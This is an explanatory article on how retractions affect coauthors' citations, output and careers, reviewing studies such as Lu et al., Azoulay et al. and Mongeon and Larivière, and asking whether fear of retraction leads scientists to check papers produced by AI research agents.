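# Coauthor retraction penalties and the incentive to check AI-generated research

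## Retractions, authorship and papers produced by AI agents

A coauthor retraction penalty is the loss a scientist suffers when a journal withdraws a paper they wrote with others. The scientist may be cited less, publish less or lose standing. These losses can also reach people who did nothing wrong, sometimes including earlier collaborators who are not named on the withdrawn paper. Losses to anyone other than the person at fault are spillover penalties. They look unfair, but they may do some good, because a scientist who will share the blame for a bad figure has a reason to check it carefully before publication.

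That idea now also applies to papers for which AI systems carry out the whole research project and write the text. Leading journal guidelines bar AI systems from authorship, so a human is named as the author and stands to lose if the paper turns out to be wrong. It is an open question whether this risk leads people to check the work or whether they sign such papers mostly unread.

### What a retraction is and how often it happens

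A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of an entire published paper for error or misconduct, while a correction repairs only part of a paper. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals keep retracted articles public, with a clear label on every version and a notice explaining the reason.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) explains that a journal's editors, some or all of a paper's authors, or the authors' employer can start a retraction. Ideally the authors sign the notice, but the editor may sign alone if they will not or cannot. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on retractions, revised its guidelines in 2025. Under the changes described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors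 should not delay a retraction because authors are uncooperative or a university has not finished its investigation. The grounds for retraction now include undisclosed use of AI and serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, so editors can retract a paper because of how it was produced, even if its results are correct.

Retraction notices often do not make clear who was to blame. Some are a single sentence long and leave unclear whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake. According to Azoulay and colleagues, notices single out individuals only in the most egregious cases of fraud. Readers who cannot tell which author was at fault have some reason to discount all of them.

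Retractions are rare but have become much more common. For the years that the older studies cover, Azoulay and colleagues put the rate at roughly one paper in 10,000, and the newsletter writer mattsclancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, cites 1.4 in 10,000 for biology and medicine. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined more than 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021 and found that about 31,000 had been retracted, or some 3 in 10,000. Among papers from 2021 alone, the rate was 12 in 10,000, about ten times the older estimates. The rate had doubled about every 5.6 years. If that growth has continued, about 22 in 10,000 of the papers published in 2026 will be retracted, but nobody can confirm this yet because the median retraction comes about two years after publication.

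Some of this growth comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and has little to do with ordinary research teams. Publishers now retract papers in batches of hundreds or thousands when they uncover these mills. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) links large-scale retractions to an annual rate above 20 in 10,000 in 2022. Retraction rates also vary by field. Computer science, where many AI research agents work, has about 4.5 times the overall rate, though Venturini and colleagues warn that databases index its conference papers incompletely, which may inflate the number.

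These figures count the papers that journals withdrew, so they don't estimate how many papers are wrong. Authors face no penalty for an error that nobody notices.

### Citations and the measurement of a lost reputation

The main studies of retraction measure loss of standing by counting citations. A citation credits earlier work and usually also relies on it. A scientist who has stopped trusting an author can cite someone else without accusing anybody.

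Azoulay and colleagues make this link explicit in a small model. Each scientist is either reliable or unreliable, and colleagues cannot see which. They hold a belief $p$, the probability that the scientist is reliable, and the higher $p$ is, the more they cite. Retractions happen to reliable scientists at a rate $\lambda_G$ and to unreliable ones at a higher rate $\lambda_B$. After a retraction, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

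$$p' = \frac{p\,\lambda_G}{p\,\lambda_G + (1-p)\,\lambda_B}$$

If colleagues think a scientist is 80% likely to be reliable, and unreliable scientists have retractions four times as often as reliable ones, a retraction lowers that belief to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 50%. If both types had retractions equally often, the belief would stay at 80%. The model also treats a retraction as equally informative about every identifiable author, which is a strong assumption when one person ran the experiments and the others never saw the raw data.

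Citations also matter to careers, but less directly than their prominence suggests. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. After weighting, 92% of them included quantitative measures of research output, and 61% included the number of publications. Only 33% of national policies and 26% of institutional ones included citations. A fall in citations is therefore better evidence of lost trust than of a lost job or missed promotion, which would need separate evidence.

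The most informative citations are those to an author's prior work, the papers published before the retraction. The content of these papers is fixed, so if they lose citations, it is because other people trust them less. A drop in citations to later papers would prove little, since a scientist may lose funding or motivation after a scandal and write worse papers.

Even so, a raw fall is misleading, because most papers attract fewer citations as they age. Researchers deal with this by a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, to invent a case, that a coauthor's prior papers drew 40 citations a year before a retraction and draw 30 a year after it. Similar authors with no retraction also started at 40 a year, and over the same years they slipped to 36. The penalty is the first change minus the second:

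$$(30 - 40) - (36 - 40) = -6$$

Of the ten citations a year that the coauthor lost, four would have been lost anyway. The other six were due to the retraction and amount to a sixth of the 36 that the coauthor could have expected without it.

The calculation is only as good as the comparison group. It assumes that, without the retraction, both groups would have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe. Researchers make the assumption more believable by choosing controls whose citations followed a similar path beforehand, or who published in the same journals. Azoulay and colleagues took the second route, comparing 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a retraction with 759 who had none. They also left out prior papers in the same subfield as the retracted one, since a retraction can put people off a whole topic, and that would look like distrust of the author. (The penalty they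 found was about 10%.)

### Author order and accountability

Much of this evidence comes from biomedicine, where the order of names roughly indicates who did what. *The rise of the middle author* (Mongeon, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes the first author as typically a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who did most of the work, and the last as the head of the laboratory. The people in between usually contributed less. According to the primer *How to Write a Pathology Research Paper*, the first author compiles the data and writes the draft, while the last author has usually conceived the project, found the funding and brought the collaborators together. The convention is loose, and large projects often have several people in each role. It also has to cover more people than it once did, because the average number of authors on a biomedical paper rose from 2.9 in 1980 to 6.6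 in 2015.

So the most senior person on a paper often doesn't work closely with the data, but the formal rules make every author accountable for the whole paper. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions that every author must meet: a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data; drafting the paper or reviewing it critically; approval of the final version; and "agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work".

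ICMJE's fourth condition for authorship commits each author to ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved. This duty mostly applies once a question has come up. It does not require a statistician to repeat the laboratory work before submission, or a laboratory head to rerun the statistics. ICMJE asks only that authors have confidence in the integrity of their colleagues' contributions, which they can have without checking them.

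The guidance is more demanding for AI. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. An AI system cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work, so humans are responsible for whatever it produced. They should also "carefully review and edit the result", because AI output can sound authoritative and be wrong. The accountability condition does not spell out a similar duty for human coauthors to check work before publication.

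### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent is a system that carries out many steps of a research project by itself, such as analysis, coding and writing. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a current agent from the company Sakana AI for research that runs entirely on computers.

A person supplies a research brief. One agent turns the brief into an experimental design, a second reviews the design, and a third writes a starting program and the tests that will score every later attempt. Several workers then explore different ideas in parallel. In each cycle, an agent reads what earlier attempts found and commits to a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks. Another agent writes the code, runs it and records whether the checks pass. The system picks the best correct program and studies it more closely, partly by rerunning it with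 single components changed to see which matter. A writing agent drafts the paper and links its claims to the data behind them. An auditing agent then compares the draft with the data and flags any overstated number or conclusion, and the writing agent revises the draft.

This process involves a lot of checking, and software does nearly all of it. The system can go from the brief to the manuscript without human involvement, or it can work as an assistant. A development version working as an assistant helped produce a paper on a method for training neural networks. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper after "limited human edits and verification".

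*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that in several earlier systems, people still chose where to look and which results to show. Choosing which results to show can involve careful checking. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting papers by an older Sakana AI system to a conference workshop. Before submitting, the team's checks on each candidate included whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Checking the code was worthwhile because the system's common failures included code that did not implement the paper's main idea, as well as inaccurate citations.

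Newer systems are more capable. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that does everything after a human gives it a problem. The system improved on the published human method in 86 of 107 cases. Agents are also widely used outside the companies that build them. Technology Networks reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype of Biomni, an agent for biomedical research.

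An agent-produced paper is one for which an agent did most of the research or writing. The supervising scientist directs the agent or approves its work, and takes responsibility for the paper under their own name. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) describes a hypothetical scientist who assigns a project to an agent and returns two weeks later to a finished draft. The scientist reads it, is very pleased, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. It is not obvious that this person meets the conditions for authorship, and there are disputes about what should follow from that. It is also not obvious that anyone has checked any of the work.

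### The argument in six premises

The argument for relying on the supervising scientist's fear of retraction draws on the argument for shared blame among human coauthors. It holds only if six assumptions are true.

1. Coauthors lose standing when a joint paper fails. If readers could identify the person at fault and blamed nobody else, the other authors would feel no pressure.
2. The loss falls on the person able to check. A penalty on someone who had no access to the data, or no authority to ask for it, cannot improve the paper.
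3. The expected loss exceeds the cost of checking. What counts is exposure: the chance that a flaw becomes public, times the loss if it does. A ruinous loss with a tiny chance attached may weigh less than a week of tedious work.
4. People respond by checking. They might misjudge the odds, or trust a friend, or protect themselves some other way, for instance by working only with people they already know.
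5. A scientist supervising an agent is exposed in the same way. Readers might accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, or they might judge the supervisor more harshly than they would judge a human coauthor.
6. A supervisor who checks finds the errors. A conscientious reader can still miss a flaw buried in code that somebody else, or something else, wrote.

Any one of these six can fail while the others hold, and whether stiffer penalties would help depends on which one fails. If exposure is too small to justify the effort of checking, or people ignore it, the likely result is rubber-stamping, which means approving work without a check that could have led to its rejection. Stiffer penalties might help in that case. They would not help a supervisor who reads every line and still cannot see the mistake, though they might scare that person away from using agents.

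## What coauthors lose when a paper is retracted

The argument from shared blame holds only if coauthors suffer when a joint paper is retracted. They do, but the size of the loss depends on whether one counts citations or publications. Citations to an author's earlier papers fall by roughly 7% to 10%, but there is no measurable drop if the authors reported the error themselves. Output falls much more, at least after fraud. Innocent coauthors then publish far less than comparable scientists, and more than a quarter publish nothing for five years. A small drop in citations does not rule out a lost career, because a scientist can leave research with their citation record intact.

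### Citations to earlier papers

The broadest evidence on prior work comes from *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013), which covers every field of research. The study took retractions from the Web of Science, a large citation database, and excluded authors who had more than one. That left 667 retracted papers, 1,737 authors and 45,039 prior papers, about 26 per author. For each prior paper, the researchers searched the same field and publication year for papers with nearly the same citation history up to the retraction. They used two of the closest as controls, one with slightly more citations and one with slightly fewer. In about two thirds of cases, the average of the pair matched the prior paper exactly, and the main results come from those cases.

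After a retraction, prior papers drew 6.9% fewer citations than their controls. Lu and colleagues report this as 6.9% "per year", meaning the average shortfall in any one year after the retraction, not a loss that compounds. But the gap widened from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% from the fifth year on, perhaps because scientists find papers to cite in other papers' reference lists, so each missing citation makes the next one slightly less likely.

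In absolute terms the loss is small. An average prior paper lost 0.091 citations a year, and an average author had 25.9 such papers, so the author lost

$$0.091 \times 25.9 \approx 2.4$$

citations a year in all, rising to about 5.4 from the fifth year. The retracted paper itself lost 2.9 a year. The damage to everything the author had written before is therefore about as large as the damage to the one bad paper, but few careers turn on five citations a year.

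Some of the fall in citations might come from scientists avoiding the topic rather than distrusting the authors. *Retractions*, by Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, examined more than 1,100 retractions and found that earlier papers on related subjects lost 5% to 10% of their citations as scientists moved away from the topic. Since people tend to build on their own work, an author's prior papers often share a topic with the retracted one, and Lu and colleagues matched controls only by broad field. But the effect of avoiding a topic should weaken with distance from the retracted paper, and the losses didn't. When Lu and colleagues traced each author's self-citations back from the retracted paper, they found that papers three or four steps away lost 14.3% of their citations. Papers published six to ten years before the retracted one lost 7.2%. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger left out prior papers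 in the same subfield in their study of medical school faculty and still found a loss of about 10%. Distrust of the authors therefore probably explains a good part of the loss.

Lu and colleagues counted every author on a retracted paper alike, guilty or not, which is the more serious weakness for the question of shared blame. Their sample has 2.6 authors per paper, so if one guilty author lost 18% and the others lost nothing, the average loss would still be about 6.9%. An 18% loss for a guilty author is quite believable, so this result is not enough by itself to establish a spillover penalty.

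### When the authors report the error

The 6.9% applies to retractions that someone other than the authors initiated. In about 22% of the retractions in the database, the authors themselves had reported the problem to the journal. Lu and colleagues found no significant loss of citations to prior work in those cases, and the estimate for the first years was slightly positive.

From the fifth year on, the retracted paper itself lost 86.2% of its citations if the retraction was self-reported, and 81.5% if it was not. So after a self-reported retraction, scientists mostly stopped citing the paper but still trusted the people who wrote it.

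Owning up may not itself cancel the penalty. Lu and colleagues suggest that the community may reward authors for correcting themselves, but they also point out that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. Authors choose what to report, and someone who invented data seldom writes to the journal about it. The comparison is therefore between different kinds of flaw as well as different ways of handling them, so an author who has kept quiet about a serious problem can't use it to predict the penalty for reporting that problem.

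Some evidence suggests that the kind of flaw matters by itself. *Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2015) compared scientists before and after retractions for error, regardless of who had reported the error. The citation rate of their papers, adjusted for field and year, rose by 2.0%, while that of controls fell by 7.5%. An honest mistake seems to do little harm to how others receive an author's work.

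Retractions for fraud may not bring larger penalties than retractions for error everywhere. Han, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers and penalties of retraction*, compared Chinese medical researchers at 20 leading hospitals with matched colleagues who had no retraction. According to *A Call to Reform Unfair Retraction Practices That Disproportionately Penalize Early-Career Researchers* (2025), a letter commenting on the study, researchers lost more citations and collaborators after retractions for scientific error than after retractions for misconduct. Most of the harm fell on early-career researchers, while senior ones stayed productive and well connected, which the letter attributes to cultural and institutional leniency. If Han and colleagues are right, the larger penalty for fraud in earlier studies partly reflects where those studies were done.

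### Collaborators who had no part in the work

*Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) tests spillover more sharply by looking at people who had no part in the bad research. It starts from 36 cases between 1993 and 2008 in which the US Office of Research Integrity found a scientist guilty of misconduct and at least one paper needed retraction or correction. The office, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, publishes the guilty person's name and a detailed account of what happened, so readers had little reason to suspect anyone else.

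Hussinger and Pellens listed everyone who had published with the guilty scientist in the five years before the finding. They excluded anyone who had worked on the affected research and discarded all papers written jointly with the guilty scientist. That left 856 earlier collaborators. To find controls, they looked for a second grant from the same institute, with the same type, year and length as the one behind the bad paper. They then picked an author supported by that grant and used that author's recent collaborators, 1,149 people in all.

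Their model of the expected citations to the papers that author $i$ published in year $t$ is, in outline,

$$\text{citations}_{it} = \text{papers}_{it} \times \exp(\psi_1 T_i + \psi_2 P_{it} + \psi_3 T_i P_{it} + \dots)$$

where $T$ is 1 for a guilty scientist's earlier collaborators and 0 for controls, and $P$ is 1 once the finding is public. The remaining terms allow for career length, past citation record, calendar year and the particular case. The penalty is $\psi_3$, the difference-in-differences. Hussinger and Pellens estimated it at −0.09, and since $1 - e^{-0.09}$ is about 0.086, the collaborators received 8.6% fewer citations per paper. A simpler version of the model gave 7.7%, and versions that allowed for news leaking out early gave 11% to 12%. The number of papers the collaborators published did not detectably change.

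Collaborators with fewer earlier citations lost more. The least cited quarter lost 34%, the next quarter 20% and the one above it 11%, while the most cited quarter showed no significant loss. The guilty scientists lost 39% in the same kind of model, although a stricter version gave a smaller loss that could have been due to chance.

There are two reasons for caution about the data. Citations here are counted by the year in which the cited paper appeared, so the figures after the scandal describe new papers, which may have been worse, and not prior work. Hussinger and Pellens answer that discouraged collaborators would also have published less. That is reasonable, but someone can publish as many papers as before and make them worse. The fall also began before the finding came out, with the collaborators' citations already 14% below the controls' in the previous year. Rumours during the investigation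 could explain this, and papers from that year would in any case collect most of their citations after the news. But the collaborators had also started with fewer citations per paper than the controls, so the two groups were never quite alike.

Hussinger and Pellens found that collaborators lost citations even after allowing for those they may lose simply because the disgraced scientist stops publishing and so stops citing them. To allow for this, they assumed that the guilty scientist would have cited every earlier paper by every collaborator, and removed all those citations from the count.

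*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, reached a different result. It covered 2,659 retracted papers from all fields. Scientists whose papers were retracted lost citations, most of all after proven deliberate misconduct, but those who had only written other papers with them did not seem to share the loss. The kinds of cases studied probably explain the difference. Of the retractions whose causes Shuai and colleagues could classify, about a quarter were for honest error, and a slightly larger share were for plagiarism, which included publishing the same material twice. Such cases attract little attention. Hussinger and Pellens studied only official findings of misconduct against scientists with prestigious funding. Earlier collaborators probably do lose citations after a scandal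 of that kind, but there is little reason to think they do after an ordinary retraction.

### Output and exit from science

The largest losses are in how much coauthors publish and whether they publish at all. Mongeon and Larivière followed 1,123 researchers who had coauthored 293 biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006, 179 for fraud and 114 for error. They compared each researcher's publications in the five years before and after the retraction. For each retraction, they also chose a random paper with the same number of authors from the same journal issue, which gave them a control group of 1,862 people.

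The 1,123 include 79 scientists officially identified as responsible for the fraud. Of these, 45 published nothing in the next five years, and the output of the other 34 fell by a median of 65%. The remaining 1,044 are the coauthors relevant to the argument, and 27.6% of them published nothing in the next five years, compared with 12.1% of controls.

Since a supervising scientist usually signs last, the figures by position matter more than the average. Mongeon and Larivière found the following:

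| Position on the retracted paper | No papers for five years: after fraud | After error | Controls | Median change in output: after fraud | After error | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 39.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% | −65.2% | −35.5% | 0% |
| Middle author | 27.7% | 22.1% | 15.2% | −50.0% | −44.2% | −25.0% |
| Last author | 20.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% | −46.7% | −23.5% | −17.4% |

Last authors are less likely than other coauthors to stop publishing, as one would expect of people with permanent posts. But after a retraction for fraud, the rate at which they stopped rose the most relative to controls in the same author position, about fourfold. Their output fell by 46.7%, compared with 17.4% for controls. After a retraction for error, the fall in their output was too small to distinguish from chance.

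These are 16 people out of 77. In a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 31%, which is still well above 5.0%. The published table also lists 358 controls who stopped, which is 19.2% of 1,862, but gives the rate as 12.1%. Elsewhere Mongeon and Larivière report that 1,596 controls published both before and after, so at most 266 (14.3%) can have stopped. The percentages therefore seem more accurate than the counts.

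The two groups also differ in who counts as innocent. In the fraud cases, Mongeon and Larivière could usually identify who was responsible, and they dropped the 20 papers for which they could not. In the error cases, they could identify someone for only 5 of the 114 papers. The coauthors in the error group therefore include most of the people who made the errors, so their losses are not clean evidence of spillover.

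The loss of output and the exits also overlap, because somebody who stops publishing counts as a 100% fall in output. The loss of half their output among last authors already includes the fifth who left, so adding the two figures would count those exits twice.

Citations changed much less for coauthors who kept publishing. After a retraction for fraud, the citation rate of coauthors' papers fell by 17.6%, compared with 7.5% for controls, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For last authors alone, it fell by 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison includes only people who published both before and after the retraction, so it leaves out anyone who stopped publishing and probably understates the harm.

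A much larger study confirms that authors leave publishing early and shows more about which ones do. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, linked Retraction Watch's database to publication records for 14,579 authors of 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding mass retractions and authors with more than one retraction. They counted a scientist as having left at their last publication, or at the start of a gap longer than the longest gap of 95% of scientists in the same generation.

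Of the authors who had left by 2020, 45.9% did so around the time of the retraction: 29% in the same year and 16.9% in the year before. This is a share of those who left, not of all authors with a retraction, many of whom were still publishing. It also includes departures before the retraction, which an investigation might have prompted but the notice could not have. About one author in eight had already stopped publishing two or more years before the retraction, so it could not have ended their publishing careers.

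Many junior scientists leave after publishing a paper or two, even without a retraction. Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 of the authors who had a retraction with others of the same gender and discipline, at institutions of similar rank, who had similar numbers of papers and collaborators and had published in the same year as the retracted paper. Those with a retraction still left earlier. In a separate statistical model covering all the authors, retraction was also associated with leaving earlier, slightly more strongly for first and last authors.

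Those who left around the time of the retraction had shorter careers, fewer papers, fewer citations and fewer collaborators than those who stayed. Authors within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave. Leaving was also more common after retractions for misconduct or plagiarism than after retractions for mistakes. Women made up 30% of those who left and 25.5% of those who stayed longer. This difference is unadjusted and may partly reflect seniority.

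The gap between the authors and their matches was also wider when the retraction drew more attention in the news and on social media. But 75% of the retracted papers had no online mentions from six months before the retraction to six months after. The average loss therefore combines a few well-publicized retractions with many that hardly anyone outside the field can have noticed.

Memon and colleagues did not separate guilty authors from innocent ones, so their study adds scale and detail to the finding on exits but can't replace Mongeon and Larivière's comparison of the two groups. Neither study shows what people did after they stopped publishing, because a doctor who returns to full-time practice and a postdoctoral researcher who can't find another job look the same in a publication database.

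### Who still works with them

Authors who stay in science after a retraction don't collaborate less, which suggests that colleagues are still willing to work with them. Mongeon and Larivière found no change in the number of authors, institutions or countries on coauthors' later papers. Memon and colleagues compared 2,348 authors who kept publishing after a retraction with similar scientists who had no retraction. Over five years, the authors with a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones. The old collaborators they kept were on average less senior and less productive than those the comparison group kept, but the new ones had more citations.

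Nobody knows quite why. Memon and colleagues suggest that some of these authors work harder to find partners, that colleagues support them after an honest mistake, or that scientists become more careful after a retraction and so are worth working with. The comparison may also be skewed because it included only scientists who had published again, which those whom nobody would work with are unlikely to do.

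In *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, Sharma and Mukherjee (2023) similarly infer from 5,972 retracted papers and 24,209 authors that stigma rarely affects collaboration. They mapped who published with whom each year and found that authors who had a retraction at some point averaged 24.9 direct collaborators, while collaborators who never had one averaged 19.8.

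Their design can't support that inference. They compared the groups by year of publication, not before and after each retraction, so the map for 1976 includes people whose retraction came decades later. The collaborators of authors without a retraction were also much more likely to have worked with each other, with an average score of 0.91 out of 1, against 0.54 for authors with a retraction. They read this gap as a sign of disrupted collaboration, but anyone whose only paper in a given year has several authors scores 1 automatically, because everyone on that paper is linked to everyone else. The score may reflect how many papers people write more than the effect of a retraction.

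### Citations to the retracted paper itself

A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues found that citations followed much the same pattern whether or not journals had flagged a paper, which seems at first to undercut the idea of a penalty. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* reports that they tracked 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached an expression of concern (a public warning short of retraction) to 38 and put some other notice on 41. The other 70 had no notice. Citations to flagged and unflagged papers alike rose, peaked about four to five years after publication and then declined.

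This finding concerns whether people go on citing a paper after a journal has flagged it. The coauthor penalty is about whether they go on citing other papers by the same people, with no known fault. Either can happen without the other. After the self-reported retractions that Lu and colleagues studied, the withdrawn paper lost most of its citations and the authors' earlier work lost none. Conversely, someone compiling a review might copy an old trial from a database without seeing the notice, while specialists who followed the affair avoid anything with the author's name on it. Studd and colleagues could hardly have detected such avoidance by comparing flagged with unflagged papers by the same man, because a collapse in his reputation would have reduced citations to both groups.

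This finding is unusual even among findings about flagged papers. *Self-correction in science* (2022) reports that retraction cut citations by more than half in the following years. *Continued use of retracted papers* reviews a study in which 240 of 250 papers received fewer citations after retraction than before. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar ones and finds that the most cited retracted papers lose proportionally more citations.

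Timing may account for much of the difference. Notices on Asemi's papers came an average of five years after publication, when citations were near their peak or already declining, and Studd and colleagues think the trials had by then become embedded in the literature. They think the result generalizes because the papers appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced. Her doubt seems right, since there were only 23 retractions, all from one researcher's work.

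### Blame, disruption and chance

Journals do not retract papers at random, so all these studies compare people who may have differed before the retraction. This is a bigger problem for exits than for citations, because a person leaves science only once and there is no earlier trend to compare. If careless or overstretched laboratories produce both more retractions and more people who give up on science, some of the excess departures would have happened anyway. The gap in departures after fraud is probably too wide for this to explain all of it, but it could explain much of the smaller gap after error.

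The career studies also cover only retractions from before 2016, when retractions were much rarer. Readers who see retraction notices more often may take each one less seriously, so the penalty for a single retraction could have shrunk since then.

Losses from blame are also hard to separate from losses from disruption. Hussinger and Pellens describe a research centre in Kobe, Japan, where two retractions for misconduct in 2014 led to a change of directors and a 40% budget cut, and half of the laboratories closed, merged or moved. A coauthor there could lose a job, a supervisor and two years of work without anybody thinking less of them. A database would record the same fall in output after a retraction as it would if the coauthor had lost their reputation. The steady output of the earlier collaborators, most of whom presumably kept their jobs and laboratories, suggests that disruption accounts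 for a real share of what close coauthors lose. That share would not carry over to a scientist who works with software, because there is no colleague whose dismissal might shut down the laboratory.

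## How blame is divided between a senior scientist and a less trusted partner

Shared blame can improve a paper only if it falls on someone who could have checked the work. Among human coauthors, it often falls on the wrong people. When outsiders can't tell who made the mistake, less established coauthors lose many more citations than their eminent colleagues, who lose few. However, eminent scientists do lose many citations after misconduct.

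A scientist who supervises an AI agent might escape blame in the same way if readers see the agent as a partner with a poor record. They will then blame the agent for a false paper, and the supervisor will lose almost nothing. But if readers think the supervisor's job is to check the agent's work, they will count a false paper heavily against the supervisor, however bad the agent is.

### The reverse Matthew effect

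In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which a famous scientist gets most of the credit for good work done with an unknown one. Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, found that teamwork makes this effect stronger. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that when joint work fails, the less eminent authors lose more. This is consistent with readers assuming that someone with such a good record can't have made the mistake, rather than holding the famous author responsible as the person in charge.

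The four researchers also wrote *The Retraction Penalty*, and both studies use the same database and matching method, so neither independently confirms the other. For this study, they kept only retracted papers with several authors, none of whom had another retraction. They also excluded retractions the authors had reported themselves, since those bring no penalty to divide. That left 276 retractions, with 732 authors and 12,290 earlier papers.

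The main measure of eminence was the h-index, the largest number $h$ for which an author has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. An author with the average h-index of 10 lost 10.8% of the citations to earlier papers. The loss shrank by 2.9 percentage points for every 14 points above that average. At that rate, an author with an h-index of 44, the average for the top tenth of the sample, would lose about 4%.

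A coauthor's standing seems to matter too. Converted into percentages, the estimates for the four possible combinations are:

| Author | Most eminent coauthor | Change in citations to the author's earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | Top tenth | +0.9% |
| Top tenth | Ordinary | −4.6% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −8.8% |
| Ordinary | Top tenth | −14.4% |

Ordinary authors lose most when they have an eminent coauthor, but the evidence for this is weak. Jin and colleagues tested each group only against eminent authors with eminent coauthors, and the gap between 8.8% and 14.4% could well be due to chance. When they measured eminence by total citations instead, no difference between groups was statistically significant.

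Ranking authors within each team gives firmer evidence. The two authors with the most earlier papers lost about 5% of their citations, and everyone else on the team lost about 16%. Eminent authors may still lose more citations in total, though less eminent authors have far fewer to spare. Authors in the top tenth by h-index had 136 earlier papers on average and the others had 13, so a 5% loss for the first group is more citations than a 16% loss for the second.

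Coauthors with no earlier papers appear to take much of the blame. Ordinary authors lost fewer citations when more of their coauthors were newcomers, and going from no newcomers to all newcomers offset 88% of the loss. Working with a newcomer is the closest human parallel to working with an AI agent, because neither has an established reputation. But newcomers had no earlier papers to lose citations, so Jin and colleagues couldn't measure whether the blame moved to them. Some of the newcomers may also have been experienced, because the researchers found each author's earlier work by following self-citations back from the retracted paper. They would probably have missed a veteran statistician whose work that paper didn't cite.

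### Reputation or division of labour

Eminent authors might escape blame because readers trust them, or because readers assume that they didn't do the technical work. The difference matters for AI-generated research because a supervising scientist may have a strong reputation and have done very little of the work. Jin and colleagues tested the second explanation in two ways. First, they accounted for each author's position in the author list, and the results barely changed. Second, they compared each author's standing when the paper was published with their standing when it was retracted. If readers are working out who did which task, standing at publication should matter more, but it gave no protection, while standing at retraction protected authors on two of the three measures of eminence.

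Both tests suggest that readers assign blame by reputation. The second is less convincing than it looks, because these retractions came only 2.2 years after publication on average, and few authors could have risen into the top tenth in that time.

This pattern is bad for checking. Junior authors have good reason to be careful with their own work, but a doctoral student can't easily demand a professor's raw data or hold up a submission. The professor can do both, but has less to lose from a retraction. *An index to quantify scientific debt* (2026) proposes a measure that would count each retraction equally against every coauthor, partly to encourage coauthors to scrutinize each other. Such an index would put eminent authors at more risk wherever employers or funders used it, but readers could still divide the blame unequally when they decide whom to cite.

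Jin and colleagues also looked at cases with an obvious culprit, treating the one author common to several retracted papers as the guilty party. These authors lost many citations, and their earlier standing made no clear difference. Their innocent coauthors' earlier papers gained citations, perhaps because the scandal drew attention to them.

That gain is hard to reconcile with the losses that Hussinger and Pellens found among a guilty scientist's earlier collaborators, though they counted citations to new papers and Jin and colleagues counted citations to old ones. Some of the retractions that Jin and colleagues used were also spread over years, so the date of the scandal is unclear. If Jin and colleagues are right, an obvious culprit on the team protects everyone else, and a supervisor who can blame an AI agent might hope for similar protection.

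### When eminent scientists lose more

The study of medical school faculty by Azoulay and colleagues seems to contradict all this. The overall loss of about 10% was much the same for eminent scientists, defined as the top quarter by citations, as for the rest. The difference appeared only when the researchers also separated honest mistakes from misconduct:

| Group | After an honest mistake | After misconduct |
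|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | −7.6% | −17.4% |
| Other three quarters | −9.2% | −9.5% |
| Top quarter by funding | −2.7% | −18.1% |
| Other three quarters | −12.6% | −14.1% |

Whether citations or funding define eminence, eminent scientists face a much larger penalty for misconduct than for a mistake, and statistical tests support that comparison. Their penalty for misconduct also appears larger than other scientists', by eight percentage points if citations define eminence but only four if funding does. Azoulay and colleagues call the statistical support for this gap more tenuous.

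One of their examples is Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher with about 200 publications. In 1987 the US National Institutes of Health censured him for serious misconduct. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati's medical college and never received funding from the agency again. But he found a job running a hospital's cholesterol centre and was still an active researcher in 2014.

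The two studies are compatible because they compare different people. Jin and colleagues compared coauthors on the same paper. Azoulay and colleagues usually included only one author from each paper, typically the head of the laboratory, so they compared the heads of different teams. A famous laboratory head can lose more from a retraction than an obscure one and still lose less than the student who worked on the same paper.

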